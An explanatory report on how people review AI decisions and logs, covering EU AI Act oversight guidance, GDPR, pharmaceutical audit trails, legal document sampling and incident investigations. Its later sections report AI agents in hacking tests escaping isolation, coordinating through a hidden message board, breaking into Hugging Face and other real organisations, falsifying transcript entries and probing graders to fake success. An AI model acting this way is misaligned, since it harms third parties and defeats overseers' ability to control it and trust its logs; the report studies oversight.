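The European Commission has promised guidelines on the duties that apply to high-risk AI systems. It first had to explain which systems are high-risk, and it missed its February 2026 deadline for doing so, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) appeared in May and covers only classification, leaving the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 23 June as the deadline for comments.

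Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a more practical guide to Article 14. It isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. One of its examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family should get, a case similar to the invented benefits office.

AESIA suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark it as wrong and give the right amount. Deployers would use the mode before launch and in training, and analyse people's answers to see how well they can monitor the system. AESIA also recommends an assessment after training and special attention to training when the data or model changes.

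The guide doesn't specify how many forced errors to use or what score to require, though both affect who passes. Suppose an office plants ten errors and passes anyone who catches at least seven. A reviewer who catches half of errors on average has a 17% chance of passing, and one who catches 80% has a 12% chance of failing. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 28, these chances fall to about 1% and 4%.

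AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real one. The EDPS recommends planting errors during live work, as airports do when they insert artificial weapons during real screening. AESIA's approach is safer, but people who know they are being tested may look harder than they do at work, and the test will probably contain more errors than usual. An office that can reliably stop planted decisions from taking effect would learn more by testing people in their normal queue.

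AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. In the invented office, reviewers would then check the automatic payments for the first time. But if the office decides 400 claims a week and each takes four minutes to check, the reviewers need about 27 hours a week. Without that time, they may confirm claims in seconds.

Two other recommendations would make logs more useful. The log should record both the action the system proposed or took and the action the person finally took. The system should also show officials how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics.

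The EDPS's paper contains more about training and checking reviewers, although it focuses on people who can intervene before a decision takes effect. It isn't binding either, and the EDPS states that it offers no legal interpretation. But the EDPS supervises AI systems used by EU institutions under the AI Act, so those institutions have good reason to read it.

The paper recommends that trainees see examples of the system's failures and learn how to respond to common ones. They should also know whether to watch more closely for false positives or false negatives. For decisions without a clear right answer, they need criteria for what makes a decision good. A benefits office could satisfy much of this with a set of old cases, including wrongful refusals and payments, and a written explanation of each.

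The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure does not measure whether the officers were right.

When there are too many decisions to review them all, the EDPS accepts sampling but warns that harm may occur before anyone looks at the case. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An office that does this also needs a random sample.

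### Draft standards

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to accompany the Act. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that meet it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. When AESIA wrote its guide, a single draft called prEN 18229-1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. It now covers only logging, and the other subjects have separate drafts.

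CEN, a standards body, released its draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment on 28 May 2026. It expects to publish the final version on 30 May 2027, about half a year before the first high-risk duties apply. Some of the draft's requirements depend on the kind of harm that might occur. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and its cause. For a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal, that could take much longer than six months.

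The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. A log could therefore record that nobody reviewed a case that needed review, an omission that might otherwise leave no trace.

But the draft defines traceability for a different purpose than a reviewer's. It requires the log to contain enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system was working like the approved version and within its intended purpose. A system can pass that check and still wrongly refuse a claim, so a log that meets the requirement may not show a reviewer whether the refusal was correct.

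Another draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), proposes a common information model for AI logs, which could make logs from different suppliers easier to compare.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, is the English edition of prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. It includes clauses on training material, overload, testing for automation bias and reviewing decisions afterwards. For biometric identification, it also covers reviewers' competence and their independence from one another. DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments, so the wording may still change.

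### Meaningful human involvement

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises, all with safeguards.

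Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer just for appearances. European data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 guidelines that the involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Adding a reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a high-risk system from the AI Act, which regulates how the organisation arranges the oversight.

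The EU's Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding Article 22 in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The EDPS similarly advises deployers to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

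Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, subject to safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO put this guidance under review when the 2025 Act became law, so the details may change.

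In row 6 of the invented log, a reviewer confirmed a refusal four seconds after the case opened. Under the GDPR, the claimant could argue that this wasn't meaningful involvement, and the office would need evidence that the reviewer had considered the file. Under the AI Act, a supervisor would ask whether the office had given the reviewer enough training, authority and support. An office with a good training programme might satisfy the supervisor and still lose to the claimant. The reviewer in row 7, who spent over six minutes and overrode the system, would probably satisfy both laws, even if the override was wrong.

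## How drug makers and lawyers review automated records

The AI Act requires capable overseers but leaves employers to work out how they should review records. Drug makers and litigation lawyers have had to work this out for their own records. Before a drug maker sells a batch, reviewers read the audit trail to check whether anyone changed data improperly. In a lawsuit, lawyers sample the documents that software discarded to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

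### Reading the audit trail before a batch is sold

Suppose a laboratory finds that a batch of tablets contains 94.1% of the drug promised on the label, below the 95% minimum. An analyst changes a setting in the software that turns the instrument's signal into a result, and the figure becomes 95.3%. The final report shows only that the batch passed. The audit trail shows both results, the changed setting, and the analyst's name and reason, so a reviewer can check whether the reason was good.

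The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the version in force, covers computerised systems under the EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality standards for making medicines. Under its clause on audit trails, companies should consider, according to risk, whether a system needs an audit trail. They should document the reason for any change to relevant data and review the trails regularly. The clause doesn't specify who should review the trails, which entries they should read or how often.

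A July 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* is much more specific. (PIC/S, an international co-operation scheme for medicines inspectors, is revising the text jointly with the EU.) Each company would write a procedure naming who reviews the audit trail, what they look at and when. Reviewers should not have been directly involved in the work.

Under the FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, whoever reviews a record should also review the log of changes to it, much as they would check the crossings-out on a paper form. A reviewer from the same laboratory may know better than an outsider which changes are normal, but may also be more willing to excuse changes that aren't.

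The draft requires a system to record every manual action by its users, and a busy instrument could produce thousands of entries. PIC/S accepts that reading them all may not be effective. It says reviewers should choose entries by risk and look for signs of trouble such as repeated work, errors, omissions, unauthorised departures from the process and lost data. Above all, they should verify the reason for each change. In a laboratory, reviewers would look closely at repeated measurements, deleted results and altered settings. The UK regulator, the MHRA, advised in its 2018 data-integrity guidance that reviewers need not check every log-in and keystroke.

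Reviewers can pick out particular entries only if the software lets them. Under the draft, they should be able to sort and search the audit trail by who made a change, what it was, when and why. A locked file that can't be sorted isn't acceptable. The trail should hold both the old and new values, and ordinary users shouldn't be able to edit it or turn it off.

Reviewers should normally finish checking the audit trail before the company releases the batch. A company can review it later only if it can justify the risk of finding an improper change after the medicine has left the factory. The FDA ties the timing to that of the data review, so if its rules require staff to review the data before release, they should review the audit trail by then too. Where no rule sets the timing, the company should base it on risk.

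Under the draft, everyone involved should also have training in the particular system, and qualifications and experience that match their duties. But the draft doesn't call for companies to test how many improper changes their reviewers find. It does suggest simulated tests of whether security training works. Many companies already run such tests by sending their staff fake phishing emails. It's easy to imagine a similar test for audit-trail reviewers.

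### From a finding to a deviation record

If the analyst in the example gave only "error" as the reason for changing the setting, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the first result was a mistake or the batch was too weak. Any significant variation from what the reviewer expected calls for a full, recorded investigation. Staff would open a deviation record describing how events departed from the procedure or the expected result.

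Under the draft, the company should investigate the root cause of a significant deviation and any effect on the product, patients or data. Staff might reprocess the original signal with the approved setting, retest the tablets, and search for other batches where someone changed the same setting. They would then choose corrective and preventive actions, such as restricting who can change the setting, and later verify that these had worked. When the company periodically reviews the whole system, it should also check the outcomes of its audit-trail reviews.

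This routine would have covered the overnight threshold change in row 8 of the invented benefits log, but not necessarily row 5, where the software entered a zero. The draft requires an audit trail of what people do by hand, so a company could comply without recording every automatic decision in that trail. So a reviewer who finds no improper changes can't conclude that the system decided correctly.

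None of these regulators' texts cites a measured rate at which reviewers catch improper changes. The FDA noted in its 2018 guidance that its inspectors had increasingly found data-integrity violations, and that these had led to warning letters and import alerts. Such actions give companies strong reasons to look for violations, but the FDA's findings don't show how many the companies' own reviewers had caught or missed.

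### What the draft AI annex allows

A separate draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI in critical applications in the manufacture of medicines, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies should use only models that stay fixed while in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft rules out generative AI, including large language models, for these applications. Companies could use a language model for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking its outputs.

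By this standard, a fixed scoring formula like the benefits office's could be used for critical work. The restriction helps reviewers because rerunning a disputed case will show what the model did the first time. But a fixed model can also make the same mistake every time.

Before a company uses a model, an expert in the process has to approve the level of performance that the model must reach. The model should perform at least as well as whatever it replaces. If human inspectors catch 85% of cracked vials, a model that replaces them should catch at least 85%. The company therefore has to measure how well its people perform first. The benefits office would likewise need to know how often caseworkers made mistakes before it started using the model, and it can't work that out from a log that starts with the model.

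The test data should include every relevant subgroup, such as each factory site or type of defect, with enough cases in each for a reliable result. The company should verify the labels, perhaps by having several experts check them independently, and keep the test data away from the people who build the model.

Annex 22 also covers arrangements in which a model advises a person who makes the decision. If a company has tested such a model less thoroughly because it relies on that person to catch mistakes, it should document the person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. For critical work, or a model that has had little testing, the person may have to check every output.

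In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which the company tests the model less and monitors the person more. In his experience, monitoring the person is harder because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that someone reviews consistently.

The draft doesn't explain how to monitor whether a reviewer is consistent. Planting known errors in the records, or having someone else review them again independently, would reveal more than counting the reviews finished on time.

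### An error that no single case revealed

Bhandari describes an AI tool at a European drug company he advised. The tool read descriptions of deviations, asked the person reporting each one a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team had to approve every proposal, and each one looked reasonable.

During a periodic review, Bhandari and his client compared the results by site. The tool had classified every deviation from one packaging site as medium or low risk, though some should have been high risk. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it assigned a lower level when it didn't find words that it associated with risk, such as "sterile".

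This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and he doesn't report how many deviations the tool got wrong. Still, it shows how conscientious people could approve a long run of errors. Each approver had an incident description and a plausible rating, but they couldn't have seen from the screen that the same site never got a high rating.

Two parts of the draft might have prevented this. Under the draft, test data should cover each relevant subgroup, such as each geographical site, and companies should monitor whether the inputs still resemble those for which they approved the model. The client adopted a similar remedy and now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

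The benefits office could make the same comparison by local branch or type of claim. If one branch's claims never receive a high score, the office should check whether the claimants there differ from those elsewhere or the model can't read that branch's forms.

### Whether the ban on language models will last

The revision of Annex 11 has taken several years. Inspectors published a concept paper with 33 proposed changes in November 2022 and received about 567 comments, according to slides by the Danish medicines inspector Alstrup (2024). The consultation on the full drafts of Annexes 11 and 22 ran from July to October 2025. Bhandari reports around 1,300 comments on Annex 22, and Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports about 2,900 on Annex 11.

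Neither revision is final. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending both final texts to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22.

The ban on language models in critical work may not last. Paris reports that many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of prohibiting a technology. EMA then organised a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a model can do, could make language models safe enough for critical work. In *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked the experts how much human oversight a company would still need with guardrails in place. It also asked whether some critical decisions would be too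 risky under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

If EMA relaxes the ban, reviewers will matter more, because a company could no longer rely on reproducing the model's answer by rerunning the case. It would need to keep the original output and its exact input.

These annexes are guidance for human medicines, but EU regulations have made manufacturing standards for veterinary medicines directly binding since 16 July 2026, including standards for computerised systems and data integrity, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* (2026).

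### Testing software that discards documents

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers often use software to sort them. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the labels and scores the rest. The review team reads the documents above a cutoff score and discards those below it. The team can also give a language model written instructions instead of labelled examples.

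Suppose a company has 112,000 emails. The software selects 12,000 and discards 100,000. Reviewers read the selected emails, keep 9,600 as relevant and reject the other 2,400.

Before relying on the software, a lawyer who knows the case reads a random control sample of emails. The software doesn't learn from these emails, and the lawyer doesn't see its answers. A control sample of 1,500 might contain about 134 relevant emails. If the software selects 128 of them, its estimated recall, the share of relevant emails it finds, is about 96%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 98% because the estimate is based on only the 134 relevant emails, not all 1,500.

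If recall is too low, the team can lower the cutoff or label more examples. It then needs a new control sample, just as changing a rubric requires new held-out logs.

A senior lawyer then checks the reviewers by rereading some of their decisions. If 20 of 400 rejected emails are relevant, then probably about 120 of all 2,400 rejected emails are. The software had found these emails, so testing the software alone wouldn't reveal that they were missed.

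Finally, the team takes a random sample of the emails that the software discarded, which lawyers call an elusion test. Suppose it reads 1,500 of the 100,000 and finds 6 relevant ones. That is 0.4% of the sample, so the software probably discarded about 400 relevant emails altogether. Leaving aside the reviewers' own mistakes for the moment, recall is:

recall = found / (found + missed) = 9,600 / (9,600 + 400) = 96%

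Six emails are a small basis for an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant emails in the discarded pile runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or 150 to 870 missed emails, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 92% to 98%. Adding the 120 emails that the reviewers wrongly rejected to the 400 lowers the best estimate for the whole process to about 95%.

The 0.4% alone would be a poor measure of success. If the team had found only 600 relevant emails instead of 9,600, the same sample would give an estimated recall of 60%, but a lawyer could still correctly say that 99.6% of the discarded emails were irrelevant.

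The calculation also covers only emails that reached the software. Teams often use keywords or dates to shrink a collection first, and relevant emails removed at that stage don't appear in the discarded pile. People can badly overestimate how much keywords find. Blair and Maron (1985) studied lawyers in a case about a train accident who believed their searches had retrieved at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the searches had retrieved about 20%.

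The team should also read the six missed emails to see what they have in common. If four come from one engineer who used a project's code name, the software may have missed many more from that engineer. One of the six may also matter more to the case than thousands of routine emails, but recall doesn't reflect this because every email counts equally.

Sampling the discarded documents works the same way when a language model made the decisions, because the test doesn't depend on how the software reached them. The team should record the model version and its exact instructions with the results, and draw a new sample if either changes.

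### When the lawyers disagree

All these figures treat some lawyer's judgement as correct. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, tested how far lawyers' judgements could be reproduced. They had two new teams review 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed when the US government examined Verizon's purchase of the telecoms company MCI.

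The two new teams agreed with each other on about 70% of the documents, but mostly on irrelevant ones. Both teams chose only 28% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Kappa was about 0.24. The original reviewers had marked about 10% of the sample as relevant, while the new teams marked 24% and 29%, so they evidently applied the standard differently.

Lawyers may disagree about a document's relevance because they overlook things or because relevance is a matter of opinion. A second reading should help catch oversights, but more careful reading won't do much to resolve differences of opinion, so a senior lawyer has to settle the standard. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, examined disputed decisions from another collection and concluded that most came from human error and that relatively few documents were open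 to real argument.

Both explanations may apply to the Verizon review, since carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why one team called nearly three times as many documents relevant as another. A team running an elusion test can address both by writing down the standard with examples and having a second lawyer read the sample independently. If the first lawyer recognised only 70% of the relevant emails in the sample, the true number missed would be about 570 rather than 400.

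Human disagreement also affects comparisons between people and software. In an earlier paper, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011), Grossman and Cormack compared technology-assisted and manual review on five tasks. On average, technology-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents and manual reviews found 59%. About 85% of the documents selected with software were relevant, compared with 32% of those selected manually.

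Those results came from two of the strongest teams in a research competition, one of them Cormack's own, so they show what skilled people could do with the software of the time. An ordinary law firm might do worse. The results also predate language models, so they can't show how accurate a model given written instructions would be.

### What courts accept

US courts have accepted software for reviewing documents in lawsuits since at least 2012, when Judge Andrew Peck approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The protocol in that case included checking a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had discarded. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck warned against holding such software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. Lawyers must make a reasonable search, but courts don't expect them to find every document.

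A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case set out a more thorough test. For reviews that used software, the sample mixed 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 the software had excluded. An expert in the case then judged all of them without knowing the earlier decisions.

This design tests the people and the software together. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but did not prove that the review was adequate. The team also had to consider what kinds of documents it had missed.

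### What other reviewers can borrow

Drug makers and lawyers train reviewers for different purposes and keep different evidence of their work.

| | Audit-trail review | Legal document review |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers learn | How the system works and which changes need a good reason | What makes a document relevant to this case |
| What the organisation measures | Whether staff carried out reviews on time and acted on findings | How many relevant documents the process found and missed |
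| What it documents | Each change and its reason, the investigation and the remedy | The standard, the samples, the lawyers' decisions and the estimates |
| What usually remains unknown | How many improper changes the reviewers missed | How far the final labels depend on the lawyer who made them |

The benefits office could use the lawyers' sampling method to check its automatic payments, which nobody reviews. If it makes about 16,000 such payments a year and finds 6 wrongful ones in a random sample of 1,500, it can estimate that about 64 were wrongful that year, with a range of roughly 25 to 140. Reviewing the sample would take 100 hours at four minutes per payment, but probably longer, because a lawyer can usually judge an email by reading it, while a caseworker may have to confirm someone's income with an employer.

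The office would need a separate sample of refusals. It could then mix payments, confirmed refusals and overrides into one queue and hide the earlier decisions, which would test both the model and the reviewers, as the *Broiler Chicken* order did. The office would have to weight each group by its real size before estimating an overall error rate.

The office could borrow the deviation record from drug makers. If a reviewer finds that a missing tenancy became a zero, the office should correct that claim, search the log for every other defaulted tenancy, reopen those claims, repair the form and check a month later that the problem has stopped. Overriding the one claim with a two-word note leaves the form and any other affected claims unfixed. The office could also require a reason whenever someone changes the threshold, and have those changes reviewed by someone outside the team that runs the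 model.

The drug makers' timing is harder to copy. A batch of tablets can usually wait in a warehouse while someone finishes the paperwork, but a claimant may be unable to pay the rent while an office rechecks a decision. The office might pay approved claims first and review a sample afterwards, but check proposed refusals before they take effect.

A regulated trade's use of either routine is not enough reason for an office to feel reassured by it. The legal sample can reveal that a process missed hundreds of documents, but only if the lawyer recognises the relevant ones. A company could find out what its audit-trail reviewers miss by planting improper changes in a copy of an old trail and asking them to review it as usual.

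## What incident investigations show about reading logs

After a death or a break-in, investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly when. They may spend months on a few seconds of a log, far longer than a routine reviewer, who may have only seconds for a whole case. Even with those advantages, investigators can misread records or find that important parts are missing.

### The last seconds before a crash in Tempe

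On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

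The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, according to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Someone who read only that might conclude that the software had tracked her movement into the road for over five seconds and then failed to brake.

But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, explains that the software started tracking her afresh each time the classification changed. A reader had to know this to see why the changes mattered.

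Suppose three entries, one second apart, place a person five, four and three metres from the car's lane. Anyone who has all three can work out that she will reach the lane in three more seconds. If the software discards the first two, it has a position but no speed, so it can't predict that she will step in front of the car.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, it had identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. The car was then roughly 20 metres from her, travelling at about 40 miles per hour.

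Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. The software could only slow the car gradually, and it alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. A reader who didn't know that emergency braking was disabled might conclude from the lack of hard braking that the software had never recognised the danger.

The driving log also couldn't show where the operator was looking. The investigators needed video from a camera inside the car, which showed her looking down towards her phone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. A second operator might have seen the pedestrian in time, but investigators can't determine that from a log.

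Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Running the recorded sensor data through that software can test this claim. But Uber revised the software after the crash, so passing the test would be weak evidence of how it would handle a different case.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment, exchanged messages through an internal server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages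 and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

The investigators had a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so one person would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

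OpenAI at first gave the investigators far fewer transcripts, about 80 and then some 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen and, after a larger check, estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

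OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It used a simpler selection rule, taking every transcript that contained the board's address and came from the relevant tests and dates. When the investigators repeated the check with 100 messages, they traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author.

This resembles the lawyers' elusion test, which also uses a random sample to estimate what a selection missed. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports slightly less confidence, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. The check also can't find agents that communicated only through other channels, though METR's searches suggest that those channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

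### What models read and what people read

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to it. It searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them, and rated each relevant entry from 1 to 5 for importance. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote summaries.

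The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only selected parts of the transcripts, mostly passages a model had flagged. The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself more than the investigators had time to read. For three of the 12 searches, METR says it lacked time to read and use much of the final results.

The models also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR therefore warns that its own account may be too charitable to the agents.

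A further concern is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol itself. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another developer could have provided a partial check. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face analyzed the logs itself with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own hardware so that the logs never left the company.

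People misread the logs too. The investigators thought a word that kept appearing on the message board referred to a phase of a project, and didn't realize until their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

### Three readings of a motive

The people who studied the attack disagreed somewhat about why the agents did it. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

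METR based its conclusion partly on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. A model read the transcripts and tagged each agent with one or more apparent reasons for joining. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the scoring and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

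These percentages are rough, because the investigators had no time to check the tags in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. An agent's stated reasoning is also only evidence of what drove its behaviour. METR has a stronger argument based on what the agents stood to gain. Many had already concluded that their task was impossible to solve as intended, so a stolen solution would have been little use, but information about the scoring might have helped them fake a success.

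The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI didn't include how the agents came to behave this way. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation should look for causes in a model's training and might take weeks or months. OpenAI searched its training records and reports that similar behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, but METR didn't check this.

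### Missing, altered and undated entries

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early, and others lost entries when the agent's computing environment restarted. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had also falsified entries, so that the recorded command or its output wasn't the real one. The investigators recognised some of these because the output didn't match what the command should have produced. All the falsified entries they found were small tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. Their first search for deception missed the falsified entries, and they added a dedicated search only after follow-up work found examples.

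OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it read. They may be describing different attempts or different logs, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August. Either way, an investigator shouldn't rely only on a log that the system under investigation might be able to change. For much the same reason, drug regulators want audit trails that ordinary users can't edit.

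The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where a transcript happened to include the time, for example because an agent had run a clock command, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

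OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what METR published, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says these restrictions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

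### Warnings that people had already read

Much of what OpenAI later pieced together had been visible to some of its staff for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using a server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

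The server failed on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand how important the agents' messages were. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It reconstructed over 17,000 events from its logs but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

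The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after another alert at OpenAI. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. The name of OpenAI's server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Neither company could have established the whole sequence from its own logs alone.

The people who received the June alert understood much of it, so better detection alone might not have prevented the breach. They needed a rule for when to stop a test, and a way to tell colleagues who could judge the wider risk. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

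OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a system that catches a known incident may also flag many harmless runs. Unless OpenAI reports how often that happens, outsiders can't judge whether staff would have taken the alert seriously.

### Three months in Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July. That day, it found some in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped the tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had accessed a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

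*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. At half an hour per run, reading them all would take about 70,000 hours, so people can't have read more than a small fraction in two days. A random sample wouldn't have helped much, because if each incident appeared in only one run, a reader would need to sample about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three.

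An earlier review could very probably have found the April incident, since the record existed and the search took only two days. But OpenAI's announcement had led Anthropic to check specifically whether any model had reached a real system. A general check of the models' test performance might have missed the incidents.

The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but someone had configured them wrongly. A reader who trusted the configuration would see Claude attacking an imaginary company, as instructed. To recognise a real break-in, the reader would have to check whether the address in the transcript belonged to a real organisation. As with the driving software in Tempe, a reader who misunderstood the surrounding system would misread the log.

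Anthropic says all three models mistook the systems they targeted for part of the simulation, but the models reacted differently when evidence appeared that the systems were real. Readers can see in a transcript whether a model wrote that it was in a simulation, but they can't be certain from it that the model would have stopped if it had known the systems were real.

### From the event to the first reader who understood it

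| Event | When it happened | When someone recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in Tempe | 18 March 2018 | At once | None |
| Agents gain administrator control of OpenAI's server | 26 June 2026 | 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July 2026 | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days |
| Earliest incident at Anthropic | April 2026 | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

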